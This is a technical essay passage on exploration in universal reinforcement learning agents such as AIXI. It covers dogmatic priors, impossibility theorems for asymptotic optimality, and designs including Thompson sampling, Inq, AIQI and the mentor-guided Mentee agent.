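Orseau's theorem shows that, for every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, there is some environment in which the agent stops exploring too early. A better prior changes where this happens, and perhaps how late, but cannot prevent it in every environment. Meulemans and colleagues understate the problem when they present it as something that can happen if one chooses a bad universal prior.

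### A prior that enforces any policy

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors under which AIXI may never take a single exploratory action. They start from any computable policy $\pi$, however silly, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Then they define a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays 0 from then on. (Papers in this field call such a state "hell".) The new prior mixes the two:

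$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter's definition of a universal prior allows. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the punishing environment and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the ordinary mixture, or 0.909 and 0.091 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. $\xi'$ is still a universal mixture because every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ also has positive weight in $\xi'$, and a program can approximate $\nu$ by computing what $\pi$ would do.

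While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every percept, so its percepts provide no evidence against the punishing environment. That environment keeps its weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ however long the agent lives, and the agent continues to expect punishment if it disobeys.

Now compare the two options after some history $h$ in which the agent has always obeyed:

$$\text{obeying: at least } V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h), \qquad \text{deviating: at most } \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1$$

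The first quantity is the expected value of following $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture. The second is an upper bound on the value of deviating, which assumes that deviating earns the maximum reward of 1 forever if the punishing environment is not the true one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, deviating is worth at most 0.091. So whenever the first quantity exceeds 0.1, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

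Suppose $\pi$ is "always pull the left lever", the left lever gives a reward of 0.15, and the right lever, which the agent never pulls, gives 1. Pulling the right lever once would rule out the punishing environment, because the agent would see a reward of 1, whereas under $\nu$ the reward would be 0. But the agent assigns a probability of 0.909 to losing all future reward if it does so. It therefore expects at most 0.091 from the right lever, and keeps pulling the left one for 0.15. If the left lever's reward dropped to 0.05, the agent might try the right one, because it would have less to lose. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the agent keeps following an arbitrary policy, its "ideology", as long as the reward it expects from that policy isn't too close to zero.

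A small enough $\varepsilon$ gives a prior under which AIXI's value is as close as one likes to the value of $\pi$ in every environment. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior then predicts a third of the bits correctly, while coin flips would get half. Under some universal machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy by Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids the failure in the bit-prediction task because it ignores any threatened loss of reward after that step.

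Leike's thesis gives a version of the construction that doesn't need a single odd environment with half the weight. Every environment in the class has a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from $\pi$, then gives reward 0 forever, and most of each environment's weight moves to its twin. The method works for any Bayesian agent whose class contains environments where mistakes can be permanent, as long as the weights can be set freely.

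An agent can stop exploring too early even in some worlds where no mistake is permanent. Hutter's optimality result for ergodic Markov decision processes requires a horizon that grows without limit. With a bounded horizon, such as one set by a constant discount factor, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring, because the punishment it expects need only last longer than its horizon.

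### Four bits

Leike and Hutter measure how strange a dogmatic prior is by counting the extra bits that its universal machine and an ordinary one each need to run the other's programs. A program for the ordinary machine needs at most $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic machine, or at most 4 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

For prediction, 4 bits hardly matter, since they raise the maximum number of mistakes only from 20 to 24 and the data eventually outweigh the difference. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no such protection. The same 4 bits can determine whether it ever tries the second lever, and if it doesn't, it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

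Their other construction, the indifference prior, is cruder and applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, the machine first reads $m$ random bits, then uses one at each step, hidden from the agent, to decide whether to swap the agent's action for the opposite one. The agent's percepts over those $m$ steps are then independent of what it does, so every policy is optimal and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so a lifetime of 1,000 steps makes every environment's program 1,000 bits longer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

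Computable versions of AIXI can fail in an additional way. Hutter defined one, AIXI*tl*, that searches for programs proven never to overstate the value they will achieve, and at each step follows the one whose predicted value is highest. In his thesis, Leike constructs a universal machine on which this search finds no programs. While running as usual, the machine also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossible value of 2 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens, and the machine computes the same results as an ordinary one. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine will never output the 2, and no program passes the check. The agent fails because of its verification step, though on a machine that Leike designed to make this happen.

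### Up, down and a locked reward

In the counterexamples so far, Bayesian planning caused the failure. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other kind of agent could do better, and their Theorem 8 gives three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The theorem does not involve priors and applies to any policy that maps each history to a single action.

For the first part, suppose a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. In world $\mu$, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so the policy's value in $\mu$ must approach 1/2. Call a run of downs a block if it covers just over a quarter of the agent's discounted future. At a discount factor of 0.99, a block is 29 steps long. An agent about to play a whole block has a value of at most $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34$, or 0.375. If it played blocks infinitely often, its value would keep dropping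 to 0.375 or below and could not converge to 1/2. So after some step $T$ it never plays a full block again, though it may still play down occasionally.

Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second world, $\nu$, that matches $\mu$ up to step $T$. After $T$, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, except that once the agent completes a block of downs, every further down gives 1. The policy never completes a block after $T$, so its observations and rewards are the same in both worlds, and it never gets more than 1/2. An agent that played down from any point after $T$ would get 0 for 28 steps and then 1 at every step, which is worth at least 3/4. The policy therefore falls short of the best achievable value by at least 1/4 at every step after $T$, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

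The agent must give up long experiments to succeed in the first world but keep making them to succeed in the second. Making the agent more patient only lengthens the blocks. The only condition on the discounting is that it is computable, since otherwise $\nu$ might not be a computable environment.

The second part rules out computable policies even under the weak definition. If a program can compute the agent's actions, some environment can run that program and give a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent then gets 0 at every step, although a reward of 1 is always available. This argument is much cruder than the first and has little to do with exploration, since it applies to any deterministic program, however good.

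In the third part, Lattimore and Hutter give the reward at step $k$ a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$. An agent with this discounting looks further ahead as it ages. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 1,000 steps, and at step 1,000,000, half falls on the next million. A thorough experiment therefore takes about as long as the agent has already lived. If down gives slightly less reward than up, each run of downs from step $t$ to step $2t$ lowers the agent's lifetime average value by at least a sixteenth of the difference, however old the agent is. No deterministic policy, computable or otherwise, is weakly asymptotically optimal with this discounting.

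Leike's thesis stresses that these results cover deterministic policies only. This restriction matters because the first proof needs a definite step $T$ after which the agent never plays another block. Suppose an agent instead plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, independently each time. That probability goes to zero, so the agent's value in $\mu$ approaches 1/2. Yet the chance of a full block starting at step $t$ is roughly $1/t$, and those chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent keeps completing blocks and would find the locked reward. This agent is impractical, since its probability of playing down doesn't fall to 0.1 until step $10^{29}$. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* later described a policy that achieves the strong form with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, for agents with a bounded horizon.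 That result doesn't help AIXI, which would randomise only to break ties.

### Whether stopping is a mistake

Genewein and colleagues see nothing wrong with an agent that stops exploring once it is certain enough. They claim only that AIXI is Bayes-optimal, and none of the counterexamples contradicts that. The agent in the room calculated correctly, and most people would also stay there given a 70% chance of ruin behind the door.

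The counterexamples give this view some support, because each is a world designed to make an already known policy fail. The second part of Theorem 8 shows that such a world can be built for every deterministic program, so failing in one isn't much of a criticism of any particular program.

Asymptotic optimality is also an odd goal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that an agent in a trap counts as optimal, since all its actions are equally bad, and that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case one contains treasure. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent that deliberately walked into hell would count as optimal under their definition, but they think this is unavoidable for learning in worlds with permanent mistakes. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that in such worlds an agent either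 gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. The definition also ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent could act badly for its first thousand years and still qualify.

Leike and Hutter accept much of this, and they doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion. They object to the prior. If nearly any computable policy is close to Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, then knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal barely helps us predict what it will do. The usual Bayesian defense, that the prior matters little because evidence corrects it, works for a forecaster that sees the same data whatever it believes, but fails for an agent whose beliefs determine which data it gets. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting early, when it knows little and relies on its prior. It then explores too little to lose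 the prior's bias. In 2005 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Ten years later he and Leike concluded that it is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of machine.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the 0.3 came from. If it summarises real knowledge about doors, the agent should stay in the room, and a rule that made it leave anyway would be reckless. If it came from a programmer's choice of one universal machine over another, "optimal according to the prior" is a poor justification for never looking. AIXI's prior is deliberately of the second kind, because the theory is meant for an agent that knows nothing yet. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources, which would in effect give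 the agent real knowledge before it has to act.

These counterexamples complicate Muehlhauser and Hibbard's contrast between agents that learn a world model and systems whose designers supply one. The designer of an AIXI-like agent chooses the weights in its prior, and these can determine which parts of the world the agent will ever examine. A dogmatic prior is therefore about as predefined as anything in a chess program, even though the designer doesn't write down the states and rules of the agent's world.

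### What would make a prior natural

An obvious objection to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that their universal machines are unnatural, and hope the negative results will guide the search for a natural one. The search hasn't gone well. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, weighting each by the probability that a random walk among them would end up at it, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

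Another idea is to accept only machines that can run a standard reference machine's programs with few extra bits, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that a rule strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would probably exclude many sensible ones. Translating programs between the dogmatic machine and the ordinary one takes 4 extra bits in one direction. In the other, it takes roughly the length of a description of the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and the last two are very short for a policy like "always pull the left lever".

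A natural machine presumably would not give especially short programs to worlds that punish disobedience. A program that pays 0 forever after the agent leaves the room is about as long as one that pays 1 forever, so the two should have roughly equal weight. But small differences in length can still decide whether the agent goes through the door. If the program for the good world is one bit longer than the program for the bad world, the good world gets a probability of 1/3 and the agent stays. If it is one bit shorter, the probability is 2/3 and the agent leaves. Nobody has proposed a principle that would fix program lengths to the nearest bit. This arbitrariness in the prior matters less for experiments that the agent can undo. At a discount factor of 0.99, the stingy lever world has to be about 7 bits simpler than the generous one before the agent refuses to try the lever, and for a more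 patient agent the difference would have to be larger.

Orseau's theorem would hold even under a perfectly natural prior, and the worlds in his proof are less contrived than the punishing ones. It is ordinary for a place to become worth visiting after the agent last checked it. The theorem guarantees that a Bayesian agent will miss some improvement of this kind. It doesn't bound the number of visits the agent makes before giving up, which could be ten or ten billion, because the proof relies on on-policy convergence, which has no time bound.

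## Agents proved to explore enough, and what it costs

AIXI explores only while it expects the information to raise its later reward, so it can stop too soon. Researchers have designed other agents that keep exploring for a different reason, and have proved that these agents eventually do about as well as possible from the position they are in. To do so, they will sooner or later try almost everything, including actions that ruin them.

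### Optimism

One way to keep an agent exploring is to make it optimistic. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) gives an agent a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent chooses the environment that offers the highest return and follows the best policy for it. When a percept contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and chooses again in the same way.

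This agent acts optimally from some step onwards. The list is finite, so the contradictions must end. After the last one, the agent gets exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. The true environment is still on the list, and no environment left on the list offered more reward than the chosen one, so no policy could do better.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps on which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$, which is unusual in this field. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, there are at most $|\mathcal{M}|\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ such steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments on the list and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For ten environments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 4,600 steps.

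If the environments are random, the agent may never see a percept that contradicts any of them. It therefore drops an environment once that environment gives the history a probability below $z$ times the highest probability given by any environment on the list. The guarantee becomes slightly weaker, since it allows a small margin of error and may fail with probability up to $z$ times the number of false environments. With ten false environments and $z = 0.001$, it holds with probability at least 0.99.

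The optimistic agent uses no prior weights. In the earlier room with a locking door, one hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 outside, so the agent opens the door on the first step. It would do so even if a Bayesian agent gave that hypothesis a weight of one in a billion.

The restriction to a finite list matters because an agent that considers infinitely many worlds can keep exploring forever. Suppose the left lever always gives 0.5, and in world $k$ the right lever gives nothing for the first $k-1$ pulls and 1 from then on. If the right lever never actually gives a reward, there is always some world that fits what the agent has seen and in which the next pull gives 1, so the agent pulls the right lever forever. Sunehag and Hutter extend their result to certain infinite classes, called compact, but not to all computable environments.

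### Exploring for information

In 2013, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described a knowledge-seeking agent, which ignores reward and tries to find out which environment it is in. It measures what it learns by how far its weights move. If $h'$ is what happens after history $h$, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

The agent doesn't know $h'$ in advance, so it averages the gain over its own predictions and picks the policy with the highest expected gain. In the room example, the first reward outside would reveal which world is true. Good news would give a gain of $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or 1.74 bits, and bad news $\log_2(1/0.7)$, or 0.51 bits, for an expected gain of 0.88 bits. Staying inside gives no gain, so this agent opens the door too.

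Noise alone gives the agent no reason to explore. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* shows that the expected information gain equals the average disagreement between the individual environments' predictions and the mixture's. If every environment describes a coin as fair, flipping it therefore provides no information, even though the outcome is unpredictable.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a formula for the information an agent can expect to gain by pulling a lever that gives a reward of 1 with some fixed but unknown probability. If the agent starts out considering all probabilities equally likely, the expected gain from the first pull is 0.19 nats. After 98 pulls with evenly split results, the expected gain from the next pull is only 0.005 nats. The agent has less and less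 to learn, and its total expected gain is finite if the prior has finite entropy, meaning that identifying the true environment would take a finite amount of information on average. Standard universal weights don't ensure this, so designs of this kind penalise long programs slightly more than those weights do.

A pure knowledge-seeker never puts its knowledge to use. In his 2013 thesis, Lattimore combined it with a reward maximiser in an agent called BayesExp, which Leike later revised. BayesExp plans in units of its effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all of the remaining discount weight. If the amount it expects to learn by exploring is above a threshold, it explores like the knowledge-seeker for a whole horizon. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward like AIXI. The threshold falls over time, so any lasting source of information eventually exceeds it.

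BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning its average shortfall over its life goes to zero. This requires a prior with finite entropy and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age, according to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. An agent whose horizon is always as long as its past would spend a large part of its life on each burst of exploration, even if the bursts became rare.

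### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and needs no measure of information. The agent draws one environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again.

The true environment's weight never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and acting on it. The agent also keeps drawing any false environment that retains some weight and predicts higher reward. If the agent acts on such an environment and the reward doesn't come, the environment loses weight. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. This property, called asymptotic optimality in mean, holds however the horizon grows.

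Neither optimality in mean nor weak asymptotic optimality implies the other, and both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of such a mistake at each step to go to zero, while weak asymptotic optimality requires the fraction of time spent on them to go to zero. The 2016 paper left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues cite that paper as proof that it is.

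In the room, a Thompson sampler draws the good world with probability 0.3, and if it does, it opens the door. If it draws the bad world, it stays for one horizon, learns nothing and draws again from the same weights. The chance that ten draws include at least one good world is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 0.97. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon that leaves out 1% of the discount weight, ten draws take about 4,600 steps. Until it opens the door, the agent assigns a 70% probability to permanent ruin behind it.

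Thompson sampling can be wasteful even when no action has permanent effects. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever and, over 1,000 steps, gets a total of 1 less reward than it would from the best lever. The Thompson sampler always draws a world in which some untested lever is best, so it tries an average of about 500 levers before finding the right one, and loses about 500 in reward.

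### When mistakes can be undone

Regret is the total undiscounted reward an agent has lost by a given step compared with the best policy for the true environment. It is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. Regret is measured from the first step and includes any reward lost by falling into a trap, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in worlds with traps.

The 2016 paper therefore adds a recoverability assumption. It compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ with one that behaves optimally until then, when both act optimally from step $t$ onward. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values goes to zero as $t$ grows. If the discount weights are also positive and decreasing, and the horizon again grows more slowly than the agent's age, then every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson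 sampling, has sublinear regret in such an environment.

The recoverability assumption is stricter than it looks if the discount factor is constant. Suppose a bad history always leaves the agent ten unrewarded steps away from where it should be. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those ten steps carry 9.6% of the remaining discount weight at any age, so the difference never vanishes and the environment doesn't count as recoverable. With weights proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the agent looks further ahead as it ages, so the same ten steps carry about 0.5% of the remaining weight at step 1,000,000, and the share keeps falling toward zero.

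An agent can have sublinear regret without being asymptotically optimal. Suppose one lever gives reward 1, another gives 0, and the agent pulls the second lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 20 rewards in its first million steps. But at each of those steps its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below optimal, so the shortfall never goes to zero.

### Why randomness helps

The theorem against deterministic agents does not apply to a randomised agent, because a randomised agent's value is an average over coin flips it has not yet made. If it will start a long experiment with probability 0.001, its expected value falls by only about a thousandth of what the experiment would lose. As in the earlier example with runs of downs, it can let that probability go to zero and still experiment infinitely often.

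Thompson sampling is also randomised, but it draws one environment per horizon and follows the plan for that environment until the horizon ends. The 2016 paper gives an example in which this prevents strong asymptotic optimality. An agent can collect 1/2 at every step. It also considers worlds where, after some date, two unrewarded steps in a particular direction lead to a better reward. The true world has no such reward, but the agent can't rule out every later date, so it keeps setting out to find it. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but its plan requires the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. The authors expect that drawing a new environment at every step would solve the problem, under strong assumptions about discounting.

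*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* introduces Inq, the "inquisitive reinforcement learner", which can abandon an experiment at any point. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, each chosen to yield the most information. It also considers continuing an expedition that it could have begun $k$ steps earlier. It takes the corresponding action with probability

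$$\rho(m,k)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that the expedition promised when it began and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The rest of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal relies on its prior having finite entropy, which limits the total information Inq can gain. If Inq kept a fixed probability of exploring while there was much to learn, it would gain an infinite amount. So the expected information from every expedition must go to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it. Once even the most informative expeditions would be expected to yield almost no information, Inq can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps,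 so its choice of action is nearly optimal.

The horizon must stay bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor. Otherwise the number of steps that Inq needs to predict might grow faster than it can learn. The 2019 paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The proof also doesn't give a useful estimate of how quickly Inq learns. To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq must choose to continue it ten times, each time with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing it on any one attempt is below one in $10^{30}$.

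Exploring at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would be much simpler, but it fails in some worlds. If the agent can observe a lever's value only by pulling it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 2. The agent will almost certainly explore at only finitely many of them, and may never learn what the lever does.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee avoid that problem by never reducing the rate of exploration. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), is also the first agent without a model of its environment to have such a guarantee. For each action, it predicts only the return it will get if it takes that action now and then behaves as usual. With a fixed probability $\tau$, it picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

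AIQI keeps weights on return-predictors, whereas AIXI keeps them on environments. A return-predictor takes the history and an action and gives a probability for each possible return. AIQI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and forecasts returns with the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities. To keep the set of possible returns finite, it counts only the next $H$ rewards and rounds the result down to one of $M$ levels.

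A return isn't known until $H-1$ steps after it starts, so the agent can't check each forecast before making the next. AIQI handles this by using $N$ separate mixtures in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. If $H$ is 66 and $N$ is 104, the mixture in use at step 1,000 has learned from the returns that started at steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The return from step 896 includes rewards up to step 961, so it is already known by step 1,000.

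Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. With probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays within any margin above $\varepsilon$. The settings must satisfy

$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^{H}\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ is 0.001, so AIQI may act at random on at most one step in 1,000 and needs at least 1,000 return levels. The smallest horizon $H$ for which $0.9^H$ is at most 0.001 is 66. The logarithm of 0.02 to base 0.9 is 37.1, so the period $N$ must be at least 66 + 37.1 = 103.1, which rounds up to 104. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, may act at random on at most one step in 10,000 and needs at least 10,000 return levels, a horizon of 917 and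 a period of 1,307.

These numbers come from dividing the permitted error of 0.1 into five parts of 0.02. AIQI forecasts the results of changing a single action and chooses nearly the best change. Rounding, the cut-off at $H$ steps and random actions together make it fall short of the best by at most 0.006 at each step. Over a discounted future, that adds up to at most 0.006/(1 − 0.9), or 0.06, which is three of the five parts. The fourth part covers the remaining error in the forecasts. The fifth covers everything beyond the 38 extra steps between $H$ and $N$, because the proof includes alternative courses of action only up to that point.

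The proof relies on constant random exploration, which gives every sequence of 38 or 39 actions some chance of occurring at any time. Accurate forecasts of the agent's own behaviour must therefore assign these sequences some probability. But that chance is so small that, with two actions to choose from, the proof applies only once the forecasts are within about $10^{-129}$ of the true probabilities. AIQI may do well long before then, and Kim and Lee report experiments with a computable approximation, but the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of when it will.

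The agent must also meet a grain-of-truth condition that is harder to satisfy than AIXI's. The return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which depends on its forecasts, so its class of return-predictors must contain the true distribution of returns for an agent that uses this same class. AIXI does not have this problem when it acts alone. Kim and Lee meet the condition with reflective oracles, which also require the agent to break ties at random.

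### Learning from someone else's data

AIQI forecasts the consequences of the policy that produced its data, which is a drawback if the data came from a different agent. Suppose one corridor leads to a reward of 0.5 and another leads to a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. An earlier agent entered that room many times but pressed the good button on only one visit in ten. From this record, AIQI learns that the second corridor has an average return of about 0.1, so it prefers the first. An agent with a model of the environment would learn from the same record what each button does, and would plan to press the good one.

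Kim and Lee prove that such cases exist for any period, any exploration rate and any horizon of at least two steps, if the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the classes of environments and earlier policies they construct, some policy learns to act optimally from the data, but AIQI doesn't come within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. AIXI succeeds in these cases, because by Hutter's 2002 theorem it succeeds whenever any policy does. So AIQI can fail even when it already has the data it needs, while AIXI can fail because it doesn't collect that data.

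Self-AIXI lies between the two. It has a mixture over environments and a separate mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It picks the action with the highest return, assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, without knowing which strategy they will follow. Meulemans and colleagues note that Self-AIXI still doesn't treat itself as part of the environment, because it keeps the two mixtures apart.

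The original proof that Self-AIXI converges to optimal planning assumes the technical condition on off-path behaviour, which nobody has shown to hold. Kim and Lee avoid the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability, and then repeat their AIQI proof almost word for word. The modified agent is asymptotically optimal to within an error that depends on the exploration rate. Its own policy must still belong to the class of policies it considers. It remains open whether the original Self-AIXI, which doesn't act at random, converges without the condition.

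AIQI is a counterexample to the claim that a general agent must learn an explicit world model. Every earlier agent with a comparable guarantee had one, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard assumed that AIXI-like agents would. AIQI has to explore, but it never predicts an observation. Its forecasts may still contain some implicit knowledge of the world, as Hibbard observed of DeepMind's Atari player. But nobody could get a prediction of the next observation from AIQI, and if its designers changed the reward, its forecasts would no longer apply, whereas AIXI's predictions about observations would still be useful.

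### Six designs at the same door

The table compares these designs, all of which need the true world to be among their hypotheses. The last column applies to the room with the locking door, where staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the good world has a weight of 0.3.

| Design | When it explores | Guarantee | Further conditions | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic agent | When the most promising surviving world calls for it | Optimal from some step on, if the worlds are deterministic | Finite class | Opens it at once |
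| Knowledge-seeker | Always | Learns to predict the results of every policy; none for reward | Finite-entropy prior | Opens it at once |
| BayesExp | In bursts, when it expects to learn enough | Average shortfall goes to 0 | Finite-entropy prior; horizon grows more slowly than age | Opens it once the threshold is below 0.88 bits |
| Thompson sampling | When the sampled world calls for it | Expected shortfall goes to 0 | Countable class | Opens it within ten samples with probability 0.97 |
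| Inq | At random, more often if there is more to learn | Shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 | Finite-entropy prior; bounded horizon | Opens it with probability of at least 1/2 per step, if $\eta = 1$ |
| AIQI | At random, at a fixed rate | Shortfall eventually at most about $\varepsilon$ | Predictor class allows for the agent itself | Opens it with probability of at least 1/2,000 per step, if $\tau = 0.001$ |

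A Bayes-optimal agent stays in the room, but the other six agents leave it with probability 1. In the bad world, they receive no reward after that. Those with a guarantee about reward still meet it, because even a trapped agent counts as optimal.

### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond the one room. They call an event, such as the agent's own destruction, accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible.

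The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose an agent carries out some plan only finitely often in such a situation, for instance seven times. In another computable world, everything looks the same until the eighth attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it falls far short of the optimum in that world and isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. If a plan has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.00005.

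This argument depends on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true world has a value approaching the maximum. The assumption is needed because an agent already getting nearly the maximum reward could stop exploring without losing anything. Cohen and colleagues state that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the assumption. AIQI does too, because it takes random actions at a fixed rate, which gives every finite plan a fixed minimum chance of being tried each time the situation comes up.

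For weakly optimal agents, the theorem shows only that an event happens or stops being accessible on a fixed fraction of steps. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer be destroyed "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. Even pens, they note, are a concern in psychiatric hospitals. The word may overstate the result. An agent could lose access to its own destruction because its surroundings had become safer, or because the danger on each occasion shrank towards zero, and neither would make it much less capable. Like the guarantees it is used to criticise, the theorem also doesn't specify when the outcome must occur. But it applies to every strongly optimal agent, including any not yet invented, so a better exploration rule can't avoid it.

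One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try it, but he never did, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable, in this light, for AIXI to stop exploring. In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, and action 1 gives nothing until an unknown step, after which it gives 1. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this step never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start, and continuing only if it gives 1, has an expected return of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has an expected return of at most 0.46, so the agent doesn't make one. It may miss a higher reward, but it avoids any further risk from action 1.

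### Mentors and pessimism

When exploring is dangerous but avoiding it is wasteful, an agent can leave exploration to someone who knows the environment. Cohen and colleagues introduce such an agent, Mentee, in the same paper. Mentee maximises expected reward most of the time and never explores by itself. With a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, it lets a mentor, who may be a person or an existing program, choose its action.

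In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. These results hold under conditions similar to Inq's, except that Mentee must also give some prior weight to the mentor's actual policy. The mentor need not be good at the task, because Mentee learns what would happen if it acted as the mentor does and can then do better.

The paper tests Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, while asking for help on about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee because it was the only learner with a mentor, although a mentor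 is meant to provide that advantage.

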